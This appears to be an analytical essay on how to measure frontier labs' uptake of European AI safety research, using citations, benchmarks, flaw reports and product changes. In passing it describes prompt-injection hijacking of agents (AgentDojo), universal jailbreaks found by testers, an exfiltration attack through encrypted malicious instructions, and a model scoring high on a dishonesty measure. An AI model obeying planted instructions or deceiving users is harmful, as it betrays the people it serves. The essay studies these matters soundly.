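More than half the references are to OpenAI's own work. The joint paper *Chain of thought monitorability*, which has 41 authors from several labs and institutes, shows how hard it is to define a European contribution. Two of its OpenAI authors, Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki, studied in Warsaw. A count by affiliation gives Poland no credit for either of them. A count by education would, but it would also count a company's citation of its own staff as evidence of European influence.

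Of the five outside benchmarks, four come from American groups. The fifth, *Humanity's Last Exam*, is a set of very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, both American, collected from nearly a thousand specialists around the world. Contributors became co-authors, and many work in continental Europe. OpenAI's reference prints ten names followed by "et al.", so an analyst who used only the printed names would find no continental work in the list. With the full author list and whole counting, the analyst would credit Germany, Switzerland and several other countries with one paper each.

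Neither result describes what happened well. OpenAI numbers its references in order of appearance, and *Humanity's Last Exam* and three other general benchmarks come straight after a paper on whether models can control their written reasoning, and before one on fairness. So OpenAI probably used questions from these benchmarks as material for its own test of that control. A physicist in Heidelberg who wrote one of the questions has contributed something to safety testing, but this is very different from a lab adopting a German safety idea.

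xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is a clearer case. It cites two outside benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. It came from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, a company that ETH researchers founded. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out malicious requests. It came mainly from Gray Swan AI, an American company, and Britain's AI safety institute, though its first author, Maksym Andriushchenko, did his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne.

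xAI reported results on both three months later. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), AgentDojo attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the version of the model that reasons before answering and 1% against the version that doesn't. The two versions answered 14% and 4% of AgentHarm's malicious requests. A developer had therefore run a continental safety test on at least two of its models, which is uptake. The scores don't show whether the results led xAI to change the models.

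The third reference, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), is closer to the adoption of a method. xAI writes that for certain domains it applies training techniques "similar to those discussed in" a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues. Only xAI's staff know whether they took the techniques from the paper or developed them independently and cited it as the nearest public description.

None of these references acknowledges a flaw that outsiders found, and OpenAI's reference list has no entry for the outside testing that led to the best-documented changes in its card. Four private organisations spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI reports that it addressed all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and OpenAI worked to block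 the specific ones it reported. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Some cards have no reference list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is over 200 pages long and names dozens of benchmarks, many of them from outside the company. A program that counts formal references would record no outside influence on it.

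### Why labs cite some groups more than others

Joint work is a source of bias. If a researcher in Tübingen writes a paper with someone at Google DeepMind, later DeepMind papers may cite it because it is partly DeepMind's own. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that AI papers written jointly by universities and companies received three times as many citations as papers from universities alone. Some of that advantage must come from the companies' own later papers, though joint papers may also be better or more visible.

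Personal connections matter for citations even without a joint paper. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the references that people and language models chose, and measured how many co-authorship steps separated the citing and cited authors. People's citations were closest when they cited a paper to support a point, and more distant when they only mentioned it. Between 7.6% and 9.7% of people's citations went to authors at most one step away. This weakens the argument that a favourable citation shows usefulness, because favourable citations depend most on who knows whom.

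A former doctoral student from Zurich who now works at a lab will know the old group's papers and cite them more readily. Those citations might still reflect uptake, because people take their methods with them when they move, and hiring may be one of the main ways continental research reaches the labs. But the citations would then show that the lab hired from Zurich, and a group whose students stayed in Europe could produce equally useful work without being cited by the labs.

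These personal ties matter less when language models choose the citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, between 0.5% and 1.6% of the models' citations went to authors within one step. However, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that models' reference lists overlapped with one another about twice as much as expected by chance, but with human lists no more than chance. If lab staff let a model draft the related-work section, the citations may reflect what the model tends to pick, and perhaps nobody at the lab has read the papers.

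### How much companies cite their own kind

Companies might also overlook university research in general, which would hurt continental Europe more than the hubs because Europe has fewer frontier labs. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, tested this with about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. They used acknowledgments to sort the papers by whether they had industry funding, public or non-profit funding, or no funding. They then compared the share of each group's references that went to industry-funded work with the average for all groups.

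Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of references going to industry-funded papers was two percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average across groups, a difference they call moderate. The tendency to cite papers from the same group was stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none.

That is only mildly reassuring for continental Europe, because industry-funded papers still cited publicly funded work less than other papers did, and two of the three most common funders in the data were the EU's Horizon 2020 programme and the German Research Foundation. The data end in 2022 and leave out NeurIPS. They are also weak evidence about frontier labs in particular, since a company can fund a paper that only university staff wrote, and OpenAI publishes mostly outside these conferences.

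*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), a more recent comparison, similarly found that academic and industry papers each tend to cite work from their own sector. It also found that papers on subjects that need a lot of computing power cited academic work less often. Much frontier safety research needs a lot of computing power, so labs might cite few universities from any country because few can afford comparable experiments.

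It is easy to confuse citations by labs with citations to labs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, measured the second in 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability, written at five companies and six American universities. After dividing credit among authors, they counted citations to all the generative AI papers:

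| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six American universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Other researchers evidently follow the labs' work closely, but these totals are not evidence that the labs follow other researchers' work. The totals are also sensitive to missing papers. The data left out one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

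Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. If the same is true of continental universities, joint papers may distort labs' citations less than feared, though staff moving from universities to labs could still distort them substantially.

### Research that labs don't publish

A lab can cite a continental paper only if it publishes on the same subject. IAPS's September 2024 map of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI shows what the labs had been publishing. To make it, Delaney, Guest and Williams took papers from the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They put each paper into a single category.

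Thirty-one of the papers were about improving human feedback, 19 about working out how models function internally, 10 about robustness and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 covered five other subjects. None were about the safety of several interacting AI systems, or about controlling a model that may be working against its developers. A group in Prague studying interacting systems therefore had almost no chance of being cited in these papers, however good its work was.

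The mapping is incomplete. IAPS first reported 61 papers, then raised the number to 80 after finding a fault in its code. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's (2024) forum post about the mapping, *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data still missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on the inner workings of models. An analyst who used only these 80 papers would miss the references in the missing ones.

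Delaney and colleagues also give reasons why labs might not publish safety research. The research can make a model more capable as well as safer, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a defence can help attackers, and sometimes staff don't want to spend time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues expect secrecy to vary by subject, with research on the inner workings of models (interpretability) easier to release than some work on attacks and defences. Continental groups that specialise in interpretability may therefore get more visible credit from the labs than equally useful groups that specialise in security.

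This problem may be growing. Strauss and colleagues saw some signs that published AI research fell overall between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons.

Even when a lab publishes, it won't credit everything it used. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) notes that authors in general cite only a fraction of the papers that influenced them, and tend to prefer papers that are already well cited or have public code. An idea may also reach a lab through a talk, a blog post or someone else's paper, and the lab then cites whoever described it last.

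### Other signs that a lab used research

Citations aren't the only trace that research leaves. Each of the others proves something slightly different.

| Trace | What it proves | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark in a system card | The developer ran the test | The result may not have affected any decision |
| Reused code or data | Somebody ran or copied it | Downloads don't show who used it, or whether they kept using it |
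| Acknowledged report of a flaw | The developer knew about the flaw | The developer may not have fixed it |
| Citation in a patent | The work is related to an invention | Patent examiners add citations, and companies never build many of their inventions |
| Citation in a policy document | People advising governments considered the work relevant | Labs may ignore the document |
| Changed product | The developer does something differently | The idea may have come from elsewhere |

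Named benchmarks are the easiest of these to collect, and counting them would credit continental Europe for tests like AgentDojo even when a model card has no reference list. But companies can run a test and disregard the result. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, xAI published a risk framework with a limit of 50% on a measure of dishonesty. A week later it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was meant for coding and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. Whether or not that explanation is sound, xAI had adopted the test without letting the result determine whether it released the model.

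Reports of flaws have a similar weakness. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that an attack still worked on xAI's assistant, although researchers had told the company about it in June. A fix is much better evidence than an acknowledgment, particularly if the developer measures the attack's success rate before and after. OpenAI did this for a jailbreak that its own automated search had found in GPT-5.6. The attack succeeded in 10% of cases before OpenAI added safeguards and in none afterward.

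Policy documents can show influence on governments and may later affect labs through regulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside references that an AI company published or that have mostly company authors. Someone could easily set these aside and count the continental papers among the remaining references. The count would show what the report's authors found relevant, but most of them do not build frontier models.

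Product changes come closest to showing uptake, but their causes are hard to trace. GPT-5.6 introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and pause the answer if they detect signs of harmful content. Academics, some of them in continental Europe, had been publishing for years on ways to read models' internal activity. None of OpenAI's 13 references is about this technique, so the card doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff took it from outside, developed it themselves or combined the two.

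Law can also produce a change that looks like the result of research. Anthropic's compliance framework covers its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If a lab adds a test to satisfy the EU, the influence comes from European regulation and not necessarily from a European paper.

### Separating use from mention

A better test would start with changes in what developers do, then look for the research behind them. An analyst would compare each company's successive system cards and record when each new test, safeguard or training method first appeared. For each change, the analyst would list earlier publications that described the same idea, including blog posts and reports from outside testers, and note where their authors worked at the time.

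A paper that came out after the change can't have caused it, and one that came out two months before may have had too little time to influence it, unless its authors had shared a draft. Earlier papers remain possible causes, but there will often be several from different countries, and the company's own staff may have had the idea first.

Interviews could narrow the list. The interviewer would ask the people responsible for a change where the idea came from, before showing them any papers, and then what they would have done without it. The paper contributed little if they would have built the same safeguard a month later, but a lot if they hadn't known about the attack until a group in Zurich demonstrated it, whether or not anybody cited the group.

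People's memories are unreliable, and staff may prefer to credit themselves or may be unable to discuss confidential work. The analyst could test their answers by including, among the candidate papers, a few similar ones that appeared only after the change. If interviewees named these as sources nearly as often as the real candidates, the analyst would know not to trust their answers. Also interviewing former employees might help, since their incentives are different.

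The comparison with the hubs could also start from papers and look for the changes they led to. An analyst would draw random samples of continental, British and American safety papers, match them by subject, year and type, and ask whether any lab changed something because of each one. This would include papers that had no effect, which interviews about successful changes leave out, but it would need large samples if uptake is rare. If labs used 5% of continental papers and 8% of British ones, samples of 200 from each side would contain about 10 and 16 used papers, and chance alone would typically move that difference by about five. Samples of 1,000 would contain about 50 and 80, with chance moving the difference by about 11, but would require investigating 2,000 papers.
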